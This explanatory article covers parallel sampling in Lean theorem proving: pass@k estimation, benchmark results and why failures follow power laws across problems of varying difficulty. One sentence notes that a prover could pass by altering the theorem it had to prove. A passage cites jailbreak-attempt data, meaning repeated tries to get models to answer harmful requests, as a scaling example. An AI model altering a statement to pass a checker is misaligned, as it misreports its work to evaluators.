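# Parallel sampling in formal theorem proving: how pass@k gains differ between easy and hard problems

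## Formal proofs, sampling and the pass@k measure

Formal theorem proving means writing mathematical proofs in a language precise enough for a computer program to check every step. Researchers have trained language models to write such proofs since about 2020. The simplest way to prove more theorems with a model is parallel sampling, which means running it many times on the same theorem and keeping any attempt that the checking program accepts. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Increasing k helps a lot on some theorems and hardly at all on others, depending mostly on how likely a single attempt is to succeed.

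### A theorem in Lean

Most current work uses Lean 4, a programming language and proof checker, with Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and proved results. The theorem below comes from *miniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021), a collection of competition-style problems. It assumes that the squares of two real numbers add up to 2, and the goal is to prove that their product is at most 1.

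```lean
theorem product_le_one (a b : ℝ) (h : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 = 2) : a * b ≤ 1 := by
  have h₁ : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := sq_nonneg (a - b)
  have h₂ : (a - b) ^ 2 = a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 - 2 * (a * b) := by ring
  rw [h₂, h] at h₁
  linarith
```

The statement, which is everything up to `:= by`, gives two real numbers, an assumption labelled `h`, and the claim. The rest is the proof, a list of tactics, which are commands that change the list of goals still to be proved. Lean starts with one goal, `a * b ≤ 1`. The first line of the proof uses `sq_nonneg`, a lemma from Mathlib, to add the fact that (a − b)² is never negative. The next line expands the square, and `ring`, a tactic for routine algebra, confirms the expansion. Then `rw` uses the expansion and the assumption to rewrite the first fact, `h₁`, as 0 ≤ 2 − 2ab. Finally, `linarith`, which searches for linear combinations of known inequalities, proves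 the claim from `h₁`. No goals remain, so Lean accepts the proof.

Lean rejects the proof if the three middle lines are deleted. On its own, `linarith` has nothing that connects ab to the squares, so it stops with an error. In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) found that this error made up 22.6% of a small prover model's errors on miniF2F. Unknown names, usually of lemmas that do not exist, made up 16.3%, and goals left open made up 13.6%.

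Lean builds a fully explicit proof from the tactics, and a small trusted core called the kernel accepts or rejects it as a whole. Lean also lets a user write `sorry` in place of a missing step, and the file still compiles with a warning, so evaluators count `sorry` as failure. The tests in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a report on a large open model from the Chinese company Meituan, also compare the submitted theorem with the original, because a model could otherwise pass by changing what it had to prove. No checker can establish whether the original statement expresses what the mathematician meant.

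### Why the same model writes different proofs

A language model writes a proof one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. For each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to these probabilities. A different draw early on can lead to a different proof. For the theorem above, GPT-f, an OpenAI prover from 2020, found a one-line proof. It calls `nlinarith`, a stronger relative of `linarith` that also multiplies facts together, and supplies three hints, each stating that some square is not negative. Zheng and colleagues report that `nlinarith` cannot prove the theorem without hints, so a run that produced the same line without them would fail.

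For a given theorem and a model with fixed settings, the single-attempt success rate p is the probability that one attempt yields an accepted proof. It cannot be observed directly, so it has to be estimated by running the model repeatedly and counting the accepted proofs.

Sampling many Lean proofs of a theorem is worthwhile because the checker rejects the incorrect ones automatically. If a prover samples 64 attempts, only one has to pass. Informal proofs would need expert readers, and Jiang, He and colleagues (2025), in *FATE*, describe that kind of reading as slow and error-prone. A failed attempt does little to show that a statement is unprovable, since one try may miss a proof that exists. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) gives this as the reason for sampling several attempts per statement.

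Provers can use model calls in different ways. Whole-proof sampling generates a complete proof before checking it. Tree search samples several tactics at each proof state, keeps the valid ones and continues from the most promising states. Refinement gives the model a failed proof with the checker's error messages and asks for a revision.

Pass@k applies to all of these, but what counts as one attempt differs. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026), k counts independent runs of the whole prover, and a single run may contain many refinement rounds. Two systems with the same k can therefore do very different amounts of work.

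### Estimating pass@k

Jiang and colleagues credit pass@k to Chen and colleagues, who introduced it in 2021 for models that write computer code. Some papers call it pass@N. For one theorem, if attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k estimates 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a benchmark, it estimates the average of that chance over all problems.

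The crude way to measure it is to run exactly k attempts per theorem and write down 1 if any succeeds and 0 otherwise. On a theorem with small p, that result is mostly luck. A better way is to run more attempts than k, say n of them, count the m that succeed, and work out what fraction of all possible groups of k attempts would have contained at least one success. There are C(n, k) such groups, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and C(n−m, k) of them consist of failures only. So the estimate is

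1 − C(n−m, k) / C(n, k).

If m = 2 of n = 64 attempts succeed, the pass@32 estimate is the probability that a random group of 32 of those attempts includes at least one success. The group has no successes only if both are among the other 32 attempts, which has probability 32/64 × 31/63, or about 0.246. The estimate is therefore about 0.754.

Setting p = 2/64 and computing 1 − (1 − 2/64)^32 gives 0.638, well below the counting formula's estimate. This shortcut is too low on average because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k bends downward as p grows, so random error in m/n reduces the expected result. The counting formula is unbiased because every group of k independent attempts has the right chance of containing a success, so the average over all groups has the right expected value. The result is still an estimate from two successes, and another 64 attempts might have produced none, or five.

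The estimator works only for k up to n, so 64 attempts cannot give pass@128 without a further assumption about p. If m = 0, the estimate is zero for every k, even though p may not be. A theorem with p = 1% produces no success in 64 attempts about 53% of the time, so some reported zeros on hard theorems may only reflect too few attempts.

Researchers in this field have long run extra attempts to make their estimates more stable. Zheng and colleagues averaged over additional attempts to get what they called an unbiased, low-variance estimate, and Requena and colleagues computed their pass@k curve from 50 independent runs.

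A benchmark's average pass@k doesn't show how success rates vary across problems, which matters when choosing k. A pass@32 of 50% can mean that half of the problems are almost certain to be solved and the other half have almost no chance, so more samples would not help. It can also mean that every problem has a per-sample success probability p of about 2%, in which case more samples would improve the chance of solving each one.

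### The benchmarks, from easier to harder

miniF2F has 488 statements, split evenly into a validation set and a test set of 244. The test set holds 80 problems from the AMC, the AIME and the International Mathematical Olympiad (the first two are American school contests), 130 from a graded set of school competition exercises, and 34 that its creators added. In 2021 the best model solved 24.6% of it at pass@1 and 29.2% at pass@8. Scores above 99% are now routine, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), and Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, left it out of their evaluation because modern models essentially saturate it.

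ProofNet contains 371 theorems from college textbooks. *Diffusion-Proof* (2026) describes its test half as 186 theorems covering subjects such as real and complex analysis, linear algebra and topology. LongCat-Flash-Prover has the best listed score on the test half, 47.3% at pass@32. This is lower than the best score on harder benchmarks, probably because the strongest systems no longer report results on ProofNet.

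Progress has been most dramatic on PutnamBench, which contains 672 Lean versions of problems from the Putnam Competition, an undergraduate contest in the United States and Canada where the median score is typically zero out of 120. In July 2024 one of its creators, Tsoukalas (2024), reported that the methods tested had solved 1 of the 640 Lean problems it then had. On August 25, 2026 Logical Intelligence published solutions to all 672 (*Aleph prover*, 2026). According to leaderboard data cited in *Numina Fuse* (2026), several other systems have also solved all of them. Moalla and colleagues solved 670 by running GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, once per problem in a simple loop with access to Lean; further attempts settled the last two.

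FATE-X contains 100 graduate algebra problems at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam. For 38 of them, the formalisers first had to write definitions that Mathlib lacked. Every model that Jiang and colleagues tested in 2025 scored zero at pass@64. In October 2026, Moalla and colleagues solved 90 with GPT-5.6 Sol, using one run per problem.

FormalQualBench has only 23 theorems, also at the level of PhD qualifying exams but from more fields. Its creators wrote on Reservoir's *FormalQualBench* page that they expected it to approach saturation within a few months. Progress has been a little slower than that. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) proved 10 of the theorems in May, and the best result in October was 14.

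Formal Conjectures is a growing collection from Google DeepMind and academic partners, with 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 were open research problems at the time of the paper. It has two frozen sets of 100 statements for comparing systems. One is a sample of statements that are not open, though only 50 of these are research results and most of the rest are sanity checks or supporting facts. The other contains open problems, so the starting score was zero by definition. Since the freeze, 17 of these open problems have been marked "solved", 13 of them with a formal proof.

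The table compares the best results with those of open-weight provers, whose parameters anyone can download. OProver, from *OProver* (2026), has 32 billion parameters. Leanstral 1.5, from the French company Mistral, has 6 billion active parameters.

| Benchmark | Problems | Best result, late 2026 | A smaller open prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (test) | 244 | above 99% (*Formal Conjectures*) | 93.3% at pass@32 (*OProver*) |
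| ProofNet (test) | 186 | 47.3% at pass@32 (*LongCat-Flash-Prover*) | 33.2% at pass@32 (*OProver*) |
| PutnamBench | 672 | 672 (Logical Intelligence) | 11.3% at pass@32 (*OProver*) |
| FATE-X | 100 | 90 (Moalla and colleagues) | 34, Leanstral 1.5 |
| FormalQualBench | 23 | 14 (Moalla and colleagues) | none reported |
| Formal Conjectures, non-open set | 100 | 78 (Moalla and colleagues) | 38, Leanstral 1.5 |

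The strongest systems have finished PutnamBench, while OProver solves about one problem in nine. Much heavier sampling of a small model does not close that gap. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports that another 32-billion-parameter model solves 59 problems at pass@64 and 93, roughly 14% of the set, at pass@2048, with 32 times as many attempts. Li and colleagues improved open provers of 8 and 32 billion parameters by training them to repair their own failed proofs. Even LongCat-Flash-Prover, with 560 billion parameters, solves only 41.5% with up to 220 attempts per problem. The leading systems use stronger models and also work much longer on each problem. Aleph Prover, for example, averaged about six hours and 2,538 calls to Lean per proof.

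PutnamBench is nearly useless for ranking the best systems but is still a hard test for a small open model. Newer benchmarks are already replacing it for testing the strongest systems. Axiom Prover leads Lean's lean-eval leaderboard with 264 solved problems, including the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a recent landmark in geometry.

### Hard for whom

"Hard" in this literature can mean hard for a given model, which for sampling means a small p, or hard on a human scale, such as contest or PhD-exam level. Problems that are hard in one sense are often, but not always, hard in the other.

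Zheng and colleagues ran the same method on the same miniF2F problems in two proof systems, with equal computing power at test time. GPT-f solved 24.6% of the problems at pass@1 in Lean but only 1.3% in Metamath, which has no high-level tactics, so even simple algebra takes many small steps. One of the problems it proved in Lean but not in Metamath was the theorem about ab ≤ 1, although the mathematics is the same for a person in either system.

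FATE shows the mismatch with people directly. Jiang and colleagues gave doctoral students and postdocs in algebra five problems each and two and a half hours to solve them. The participants solved 73% of the problems they tried from FATE-H, the easier sister set at honours and graduate level, and 21% of those from FATE-X. The best models of the time solved 3% and 0% in Lean, with 64 attempts at each problem. Much of the difficulty was in turning an argument into valid Lean, since the models' informal reasoning was correct noticeably more often than their formal proofs. A year later, a model solved 90 of the 100 FATE-X problems, far above the human figure, but the conditions were very different. The people wrote ordinary proofs under a time limit, while the model worked in Lean with a budget of about $38 per problem and no such limit.

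## How success grows with the number of samples

The benefit of extra attempts at a theorem depends on p, the model's success rate on a single attempt. The table shows the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^k, for three theorems that the model proves in 30%, 1% and 0.01% of its attempts.

| p | k = 1 | k = 32 | k = 1,024 | k = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 99.999% | about 100% | about 100% |
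| 0.01 | 1% | 27.5% | 99.997% | about 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.32% | 9.7% | 55.9% |

The first theorem has a 97% chance of being proved within ten attempts, and the other 22 in a run of 32 add less than three percentage points. The second is unlikely to be proved within 32 attempts but almost certain to be within 1,024. The third still has about an even chance after 8,192.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that each succeeds with the same probability p. As Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, it therefore does not cover methods in which later attempts depend on earlier ones, such as repairing a failed answer using error messages.

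### Which theorems gain from a larger budget

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) derives two simple bounds on the chance of proving a theorem within k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, that chance is at most kp and at least 1 − e^(−kp). For a theorem with p = 0.0001, 32 attempts therefore give at most a 0.32% chance of success. The chance stays below 5% with fewer than 0.05/p attempts and is above 95% with more than 3/p, so nearly the whole rise happens while k grows by a factor of 60, or about six doublings. For a theorem with p 100 times smaller, the same rise happens at values of k 100 times larger.

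If at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds with probability s, then 2k attempts all fail with probability (1 − s)². Doubling the number of attempts therefore raises the chance of success from s to 1 − (1 − s)², a gain of s(1 − s). This gain is largest at s = 50%, where it is 25 percentage points. It is 9 points at both s = 10% and s = 90%.

A theorem has a 50% chance of being proved within k attempts when p is about 0.69/k, which is 2.1% for k = 32 and 0.068% for k = 1,024. Doubling k raises that chance by at least 10 percentage points when p is between roughly 0.12/k and 2.2/k. For the step from 32 to 64 attempts, this range is 0.4% to 6.6%, and for the step from 1,024 to 2,048 it is 0.012% to 0.21%. The two ranges don't overlap, so different theorems gain this much from each doubling. A theorem is hard for sampling when p is well below 1/k, so a theorem that is hard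 at one budget can be easy at a larger one.

The value of one more attempt follows the same pattern. Attempt k + 1 matters only if it succeeds after the first k have failed, which has probability p(1 − p)^k. This is largest at p = 1/(k + 1). Training directly on pass@k also puts the most weight on problems with this success rate, which is about 1% for pass@100, according to *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares ways of weighting problems when a model learns from its own successes and failures. In its experiments, though, pass@100 improved most when training concentrated on problems with success rates between 25% and 40%. Part of the reason is probably that a model rarely solves harder problems during training, so it has few correct solutions to learn from.

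### A benchmark with easy and hard problems

Pass@k for a benchmark is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over its problems, where p is the chance that a single attempt solves the problem. Putting the average p into the formula instead overstates pass@k whenever p differs between problems and k is at least 2, as Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts*. They also prove that spreading the values of p further apart around the same average can only widen the gap. Extra attempts add little on easy problems, which the first few attempts usually solve, or on very hard ones.

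Their title refers to tasks without a reliable checker, where a system has to choose one answer by vote and extra samples can make a wrong answer more likely to win. Lean avoids this problem because it can identify any valid proof among the samples, so pass@k cannot fall as k grows. Bay and Yearick show that pass@k approaches a limit of 1 minus the share of problems with p = 0.

How fast it gets there depends on how p varies between problems. A convenient description is the Beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. The density at p is proportional to

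p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1),

and the average is a/(a + b). The parameter a controls what happens near p = 0. If a is below 1, the density rises without limit as p approaches zero, so many problems have tiny success rates. If a is well above 1, there are few such problems.

The average failure rate after k attempts, F(k), is the average of (1 − p)^k over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^k only changes the exponent of (1 − p) from b − 1 to b + k − 1, so the integral has the same form as before:

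F(k) = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b).

Here B(a, b) is the Beta function, the integral of p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1) from 0 to 1. It can be written with the gamma function Γ, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole:

F(k) = [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + k) / Γ(a + b + k)].

The first bracket doesn't depend on k, and for large k the second is close to k^(−a). The average failure rate therefore falls as a power of k, even though the failure rate of each problem falls exponentially.

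This happens because the easy problems are solved first. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar et al., 2026) shows that if p starts with a Beta(a, b) distribution, then among the problems still unsolved after n attempts it has a Beta(a, b + n) distribution. The average success rate on those problems is a/(a + b + n), or about a/n when n is large. Attempt number 1,000 therefore solves about a/1,000 of the remaining problems, and attempt number 2,000 solves about half that share. The sum of a/n from n = 1 to k is roughly a × ln k, so the logarithm of the unsolved share falls by about that much over k attempts, which makes the unsolved share roughly proportional to k^(−a), the same power law as before.

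For example, a = 0.5 and b = 4.5 give an average p of 10%. The table compares a benchmark with these values to one where every problem has p = 10%.

| Attempts per problem | Unsolved if every p is 10% | Unsolved with the Beta spread | Average p of what is left, Beta spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 8.3% |
| 8 | 43.0% | 58.9% | 3.8% |
| 32 | 3.4% | 34.3% | 1.4% |
| 128 | 0.0001% | 17.9% | 0.38% |
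| 512 | about 0 | 9.1% | 0.10% |
| 2,048 | about 0 | 4.6% | 0.024% |

Both benchmarks have the same pass@1, but at k = 32 nearly all of the first is solved, while about a third of the second is not. On the second benchmark, each further fourfold increase in samples roughly halves the unsolved share, from 34.3% at k = 32 to 17.9% at 128, 9.1% at 512 and 4.6% at 2,048, consistent with a k^(−0.5) power law. Going from 8 to 32 samples reduces the unsolved share by less than half because the power law is only an approximation for large k.

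Each halving of the failures takes more samples than the one before. Going from 32 to 128 samples solves another 16% of the problems and takes 96 more samples per unsolved problem. Going from 512 to 2,048 solves another 4.5% and takes 1,536 more. For a general exponent a, halving the failures takes 2^(1/a) times as many samples, which is twice as many for a = 1, four times for a = 0.5 and 32 times for a = 0.2.

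### Where the power law comes from

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on mathematics and coding tasks and found that the logarithm of pass@k often followed a power law in k. There was no good explanation for this pattern at the time. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that it is odd, because the formula for a single problem predicts exponential rather than power-law scaling.

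In two sets of data, the failure rate on each individual problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts, while the average across problems still followed a power law in most cases. One set came from Pythia, a family of small open models, on 128 competition problems stated in ordinary language. The other came from attempts to jailbreak AI models, meaning to get them to comply with harmful requests that they should refuse, using 159 such requests. The same mathematics applies to jailbreaking because each attempt either works or doesn't.

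They then proved that the power law does not require a Beta distribution. If the density of p behaves like p^(a−1) near zero, the average failure rate falls like k^(−a) for large k, whatever the shape of the distribution among easier problems. The converse also holds under mild conditions, so a benchmark with such a power law must have that density near zero.

After k attempts, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with a per-attempt success probability p below about 1/k. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(a−1), the share of problems with p below a small number x is proportional to x^a. Setting x = 1/k shows that the share still unsolved after k attempts is roughly proportional to k^(−a).

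Several groups have estimated the exponent, though none of the estimates below comes from a Lean prover. In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) fitted a Beta distribution to the curves of Brown and colleagues. (Levi uses p for the probability of failure, so the exponent there is the second parameter, β.) Meir and colleagues fitted the failure rates of a small Llama model on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and of a coding agent on real software bugs from SWE-bench Lite.

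| Fitted by | Task | Exponent | Samples needed to halve failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Competition problems, seven Pythia models | 0.19 to 0.37 | 36 to 6.5 times as many |
| Levi | Coding and mathematics, several models | about 0.35 | about 7 times |
| Meir and colleagues | HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | about 8 times |
| Meir and colleagues | SWE-bench Lite, coding agent | 0.12 | about 320 times |

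The last column is a rough guide. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the negative logarithm of pass@k, which is close to the failure rate only when the model solves most of the problems. The software-bug data stop at 250 attempts, so nobody has observed the effect of 320 times as many samples there.

The fits are decent but not exact. For the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, the fitted curve gives a success rate of 0.14% at one attempt and 61% at 10,000, while the measured values in Brown and colleagues' data are 0.27% and 57%.

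If the exponent is below 1, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is infinite. A single problem takes 1/p attempts on average, and with enough problems near p = 0, the average of 1/p is infinite. On a real benchmark, the expected total would be finite as long as no problem has p = 0, but a few of the hardest problems would make up most of it. Meir and colleagues use this result as the starting point for their method of moving on to another problem after each failure.

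Brown and colleagues also noticed that models from the same family trace similar S-shaped curves when pass@k is plotted against the logarithm of k, with the stronger models' curves further to the left. A stronger model would produce this shift if it multiplied every small p by about the same factor, because doubling a small p has nearly the same effect as doubling k. A shift can't fully explain the differences between models, though, since it would not change the exponent, and for Pythia the fitted exponent rises steadily with model size, from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest.

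### When the power law fails

The clearest exception in the jailbreaking data is Llama 3 8B IT, whose average failure rate fell faster than any power law. The six other models had fitted exponents between 0.26 and 0.49. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request succeeded against Llama 3 8B IT at least once within the sampling budget, so no group of requests had a success rate close to zero.

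If the smallest success rate in a set of problems is 1%, the average failure rate after k attempts is at most 0.99^k, which is 0.003% at k = 1,024. Schaeffer and colleagues show that when success rates are spread evenly over an interval, the average failure rate falls like 1/k if the interval starts at zero and exponentially if it starts above zero. Every finite benchmark has a smallest nonzero success rate, so a power law such as 1/k can hold only up to a certain number of attempts. Beyond that, only problems with a success rate of zero remain unsolved, if there are any.

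Those problems cause a departure in the other direction, because the failure rate levels off above zero. To account for this, Levi adds a factor that caps pass@k below 100%. In Lean, a statement that is false because someone formalised it wrongly has p = 0 as long as the checker is sound.

A curve can also look like a power law at small k and then change. Kazdan and colleagues give the example of a failure rate that is the sum of two power laws, a large term that falls quickly and a small one that falls slowly. If the failure rate is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1, for instance, it falls by a factor of six between 1 and 10 attempts but by only about a fifth between 1,000 and 10,000. The early gains come mostly from easier problems, and the slow term becomes visible only after those are solved. This is one reason pass@k at large budgets is difficult to predict from a few samples.

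Levi shows that the curves can also be fitted without any spread of difficulty, by giving every problem the same failure rate and assuming that successive attempts add less and less new information. The k attempts then count as only 1 + 2^(−κ) + 3^(−κ) + … + k^(−κ) independent ones, where κ is a fitted number. Both explanations match the average curve well at large k, so distinguishing them requires results for individual problems. Under Levi's explanation, failures on each problem would fall more slowly than exponentially, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that they fall exponentially. Bay and Yearick also measured the dependence between attempts at the same problem and found it close to zero. The spread of difficulty is therefore the better explanation for independent draws from a fixed model.

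It is less clear why problem difficulty should have the spread that produces a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers choose problems with a range of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to pay attention to data that follow a neat law. Neither reason guarantees a power law for Lean proofs, and Brown and colleagues' fit was worst on the one Lean task they tested, a part of miniF2F.

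### Three measures of a gain

Suppose a prover solves a share S of a benchmark with a small budget and a larger share T with a bigger one. The improvement can be stated in three ways:

- The gain in percentage points is T − S.
- The ratio of problems solved is T / S.
- The share of failures removed is (T − S) / (1 − S).

If a theorem has success chance s at a given budget, doubling the budget adds s(1 − s) to that chance, multiplies it by 2 − s, and removes a share s of the failures. The multiplier is always higher for the harder theorem, while the share of failures removed is always higher for the easier one. At s = 10%, doubling adds 9 percentage points, multiplies the success chance by 1.9, and removes 10% of failures. At s = 90%, it also adds 9 points, but it multiplies the chance by only 1.1 and removes 90% of failures.

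The same conflict appears between whole benchmarks. The numbers in this table are invented, and each row describes a set of 100 problems.

| Set | Solved, small budget | Solved, large budget | Gain in points | Ratio | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 96 | 6 | 1.07 | 60% |
| Medium | 40 | 60 | 20 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Hard | 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6% |

With the larger sampling budget, the prover solves six more problems in the easy set and six more in the hard set. Which set benefits more depends on the measure. The number of problems solved quadruples in the hard set, which is the largest relative increase. However, the larger budget removes more than half of the remaining failures in the easy set and only a small fraction of those in the hard set. In percentage points, the easy and hard sets gain equally, and the medium set gains the most.

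Percentage points are the most useful measure of how many more theorems a larger budget will prove, but they favour benchmarks whose problems have a per-attempt success rate p near 1/k at the budgets tested. A benchmark can therefore look unresponsive to extra sampling at 32 attempts and responsive at 1,000, or the reverse.

The ratio depends heavily on the starting point. It can't exceed the factor by which the budget grew, and it comes close to that limit when nearly all problems have p far below 1/k. Doubling the budget then nearly doubles the number solved, even if that is only from 1 problem in 1,000 to 2. Such small counts are also noisy, so a high ratio on a hard benchmark may be partly luck.

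The share of failures removed is the best measure of gains when failures follow a power law. If failures fall like k^(−a), multiplying any sufficiently large sampling budget by m removes a share 1 − m^(−a) of them. With a = 0.5, every fourfold increase removes half. If some statements are unprovable, however, they remain failures at every budget, so including them understates the prover's gains on the rest.

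*Pythagoras-Prover* reports a model that solves 48 of the 672 PutnamBench problems at pass@32 and 93 at pass@2048. With 64 times as many attempts, the model solves 1.9 times as many problems, but its pass rate rises by 6.7 percentage points and 93% of its failures remain. These measures give very different impressions of the same gain, so a reader needs both pass@k values and their sample budgets to judge any one of them.

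## Measured gains on easy and hard theorems

The direct way to compare gains on easy and hard theorems is to run one prover on several benchmarks and raise the budget by the same factor on all of them. *OProver*, from the open research community M-A-P, reports this comparison for a 32-billion-parameter model on five Lean benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, PutnamBench, MathOlympiadBench (360 recent competition problems) and ProverBench (325 olympiad and undergraduate problems). The budget B, the number of model calls allowed per problem, grew from 8 to 256. The last three columns of the table apply the three measures of a gain to the paper's scores.

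| Benchmark | Solved, B = 8 | Solved, B = 256 | Gain in points | Ratio | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 87.5% | 92.8% | 5.3 | 1.06 | 42% |
| ProverBench | 51.3% | 56.9% | 5.6 | 1.11 | 11% |
| ProofNet | 25.6% | 32.8% | 7.2 | 1.28 | 10% |
| MathOlympiadBench | 15.5% | 22.0% | 6.5 | 1.42 | 8% |
| PutnamBench | 6.4% | 11.3% | 4.9 | 1.77 | 5% |

The five gains are close together in percentage points, and they don't follow difficulty, since the easiest and hardest benchmarks are two of the three that gained least. The differences are also within the noise. The gains on miniF2F and ProofNet are each about 13 problems, and a count that small is uncertain by three or four problems either way, which is 1.5 points on miniF2F and 2 points on ProofNet.

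Of the other two measures, the ratio rises at every row going down the table, and the share of failures removed falls at every row. Similar gains in points produce both trends by arithmetic alone, as in the previous section's invented example, so neither trend adds much to the finding that the gains were similar.

The gains also shrink as the budget grows. On ProofNet, going from 8 calls to 16 added 2.1 points, while going from 128 to 256 added 0.9. The curves for miniF2F and ProverBench flattened sooner, and the PutnamBench curve kept a fairly steady slope throughout. The OProver paper attributes that steadiness to the low starting score, which leaves more room for improvement. That can't be the only explanation, because PutnamBench had the most room of the five benchmarks and gained the fewest points. A steady slope requires theorems with success rates spread across the range where added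 calls make a difference. PutnamBench seems to have some of those, along with many that are far out of reach.

### What the budget counts

OProver's budget is the number of refinement rounds multiplied by the number of samples per round, so 256 calls can mean only 16 independent attempts at a theorem, each with up to 16 rounds of repair. For each budget, OProver reports the best of several ways to split the calls, and the best split differed between benchmarks. Picking the split after seeing the scores inflates them a little.

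A second experiment in the same paper indicates roughly how much the repair rounds help. Without compiler feedback, the model wrote 32 proofs per theorem in a single round and solved 88.4% of miniF2F and 7.0% of PutnamBench. Eight calls with feedback had solved 87.5% and 6.4%. The two results are within one point of each other on all five benchmarks, so one call in OProver's repair loop was as effective as roughly four plain samples at this scale. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k therefore doesn't describe the table above, and the table's last column doesn't show the effect of sampling alone.

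### A prover that starts afresh each time

*Pythagoras-Prover* is a cleaner case, because its 32-billion-parameter model begins every attempt from the bare statement and never sees an error message. Converted to whole problems, its results are:

| Attempts per problem | miniF2F, of 244 | PutnamBench, of 672 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 219 (89.8%) | 48 (7.1%) |
| 64 | – | 59 (8.8%) |
| 1,024 | 226 (92.6%) | 88 (13.1%) |
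| 2,048 | 227 (93.0%) | 93 (13.8%) |

Going from 32 to 2,048 attempts adds 3.3 points on miniF2F and 6.7 on PutnamBench. The harder benchmark gains about twice as many points here, whereas OProver's two gains were about equal. The most likely reason is that this comparison starts at 32 attempts rather than 8 calls. After 32 attempts, the model has already proved almost every miniF2F theorem that needs only a handful of tries.

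A theorem has an even chance of being solved in 32 attempts if its per-attempt success rate p is about 2.1%, and in 2,048 attempts if p is about 0.03%. These numbers imply that, roughly, 90% of miniF2F theorems have a success rate above that range, 3% are inside it and 7% are below it. On PutnamBench the split is about 7%, 7% and 86%. Extra sampling in this range helps only with the middle group, which is small in both benchmarks. Most of the other miniF2F theorems are already solved at 32 attempts, while most of the other PutnamBench theorems are still far from solved at 2,048.

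Gains on PutnamBench slow down too. The first doubling added 11 problems, the next four added about 7 each, and the last added 5. The last doubling on miniF2F added one problem.

The cost of that last doubling looks different if the prover spends attempts only on theorems it hasn't solved yet, as anyone paying for them would. miniF2F had 18 unsolved theorems at that point, so 1,024 more attempts on each comes to about 18,000 attempts for one new proof. PutnamBench had 584, which comes to about 600,000 attempts for five new proofs, or 120,000 per proof. An unsolved miniF2F theorem was still the better bet. There were just hardly any left. (One proof is a flimsy basis for a rate, so the gap could easily be smaller or larger.)

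The gain from a single doubling of attempts can be misleading. The 4-billion-parameter version of the same prover solved 210 miniF2F theorems at 32 attempts, 215 at 1,024 and 219 at 2,048. The five doublings from 32 to 1,024 added five theorems, and the next doubling added four. The larger last gain could reflect a real cluster of theorems with success rates near 1 in 1,500, but with counts this small it's more likely to be luck.

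### One benchmark, provers of different strength

Changing the prover while keeping the same theorems also varies difficulty, since a theorem is harder for a weaker model. *Pythagoras-Prover* collects published miniF2F scores at both 32 and 8,192 attempts for several open Lean provers, including Kimina-Prover, Goedel-Prover-V2 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which is from the Chinese company DeepSeek. None of these scores involves repair.

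| Prover | Pass@32 | Pass@8192 | Gain in points | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview, 72B | 68.9% | 80.7% | 11.9 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | 75.6% | 82.0% | 6.4 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | 82.4% | 88.9% | 6.5 | 37% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8B | 84.6% | 90.2% | 5.6 | 36% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 88.1% | 92.2% | 4.1 | 34% |

The weakest prover gains almost three times as many points as the strongest, but the share of missed theorems that provers go on to solve varies much less. With 256 times as many attempts, four of the five solve a little over a third of the theorems they had missed.

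If failures followed a power law in the number of attempts, these shares would put the exponent at about 0.08, lower than any of the exponents fitted on coding and ordinary-language mathematics, which ran from 0.12 to 0.37. Two points per prover can't establish a power law, but both Goedel-Prover-V2 models also have a score at 1,024 attempts, and their curves differ. The larger model solved 215 theorems at 32 attempts, 224 at 1,024 and 225 at 8,192. The first 32-fold increase removed 9 of its 29 failures and the next eightfold increase removed 1 of the remaining 20, so its curve is flattening. The smaller model went from 84.6% to 87.9% and then to 90.2%, which removed 21% of its failures in the first step and 19% of the rest in the second. An exponent of 0.08 would give 24% and 15%, so this curve shows no flattening and is compatible with a power law.

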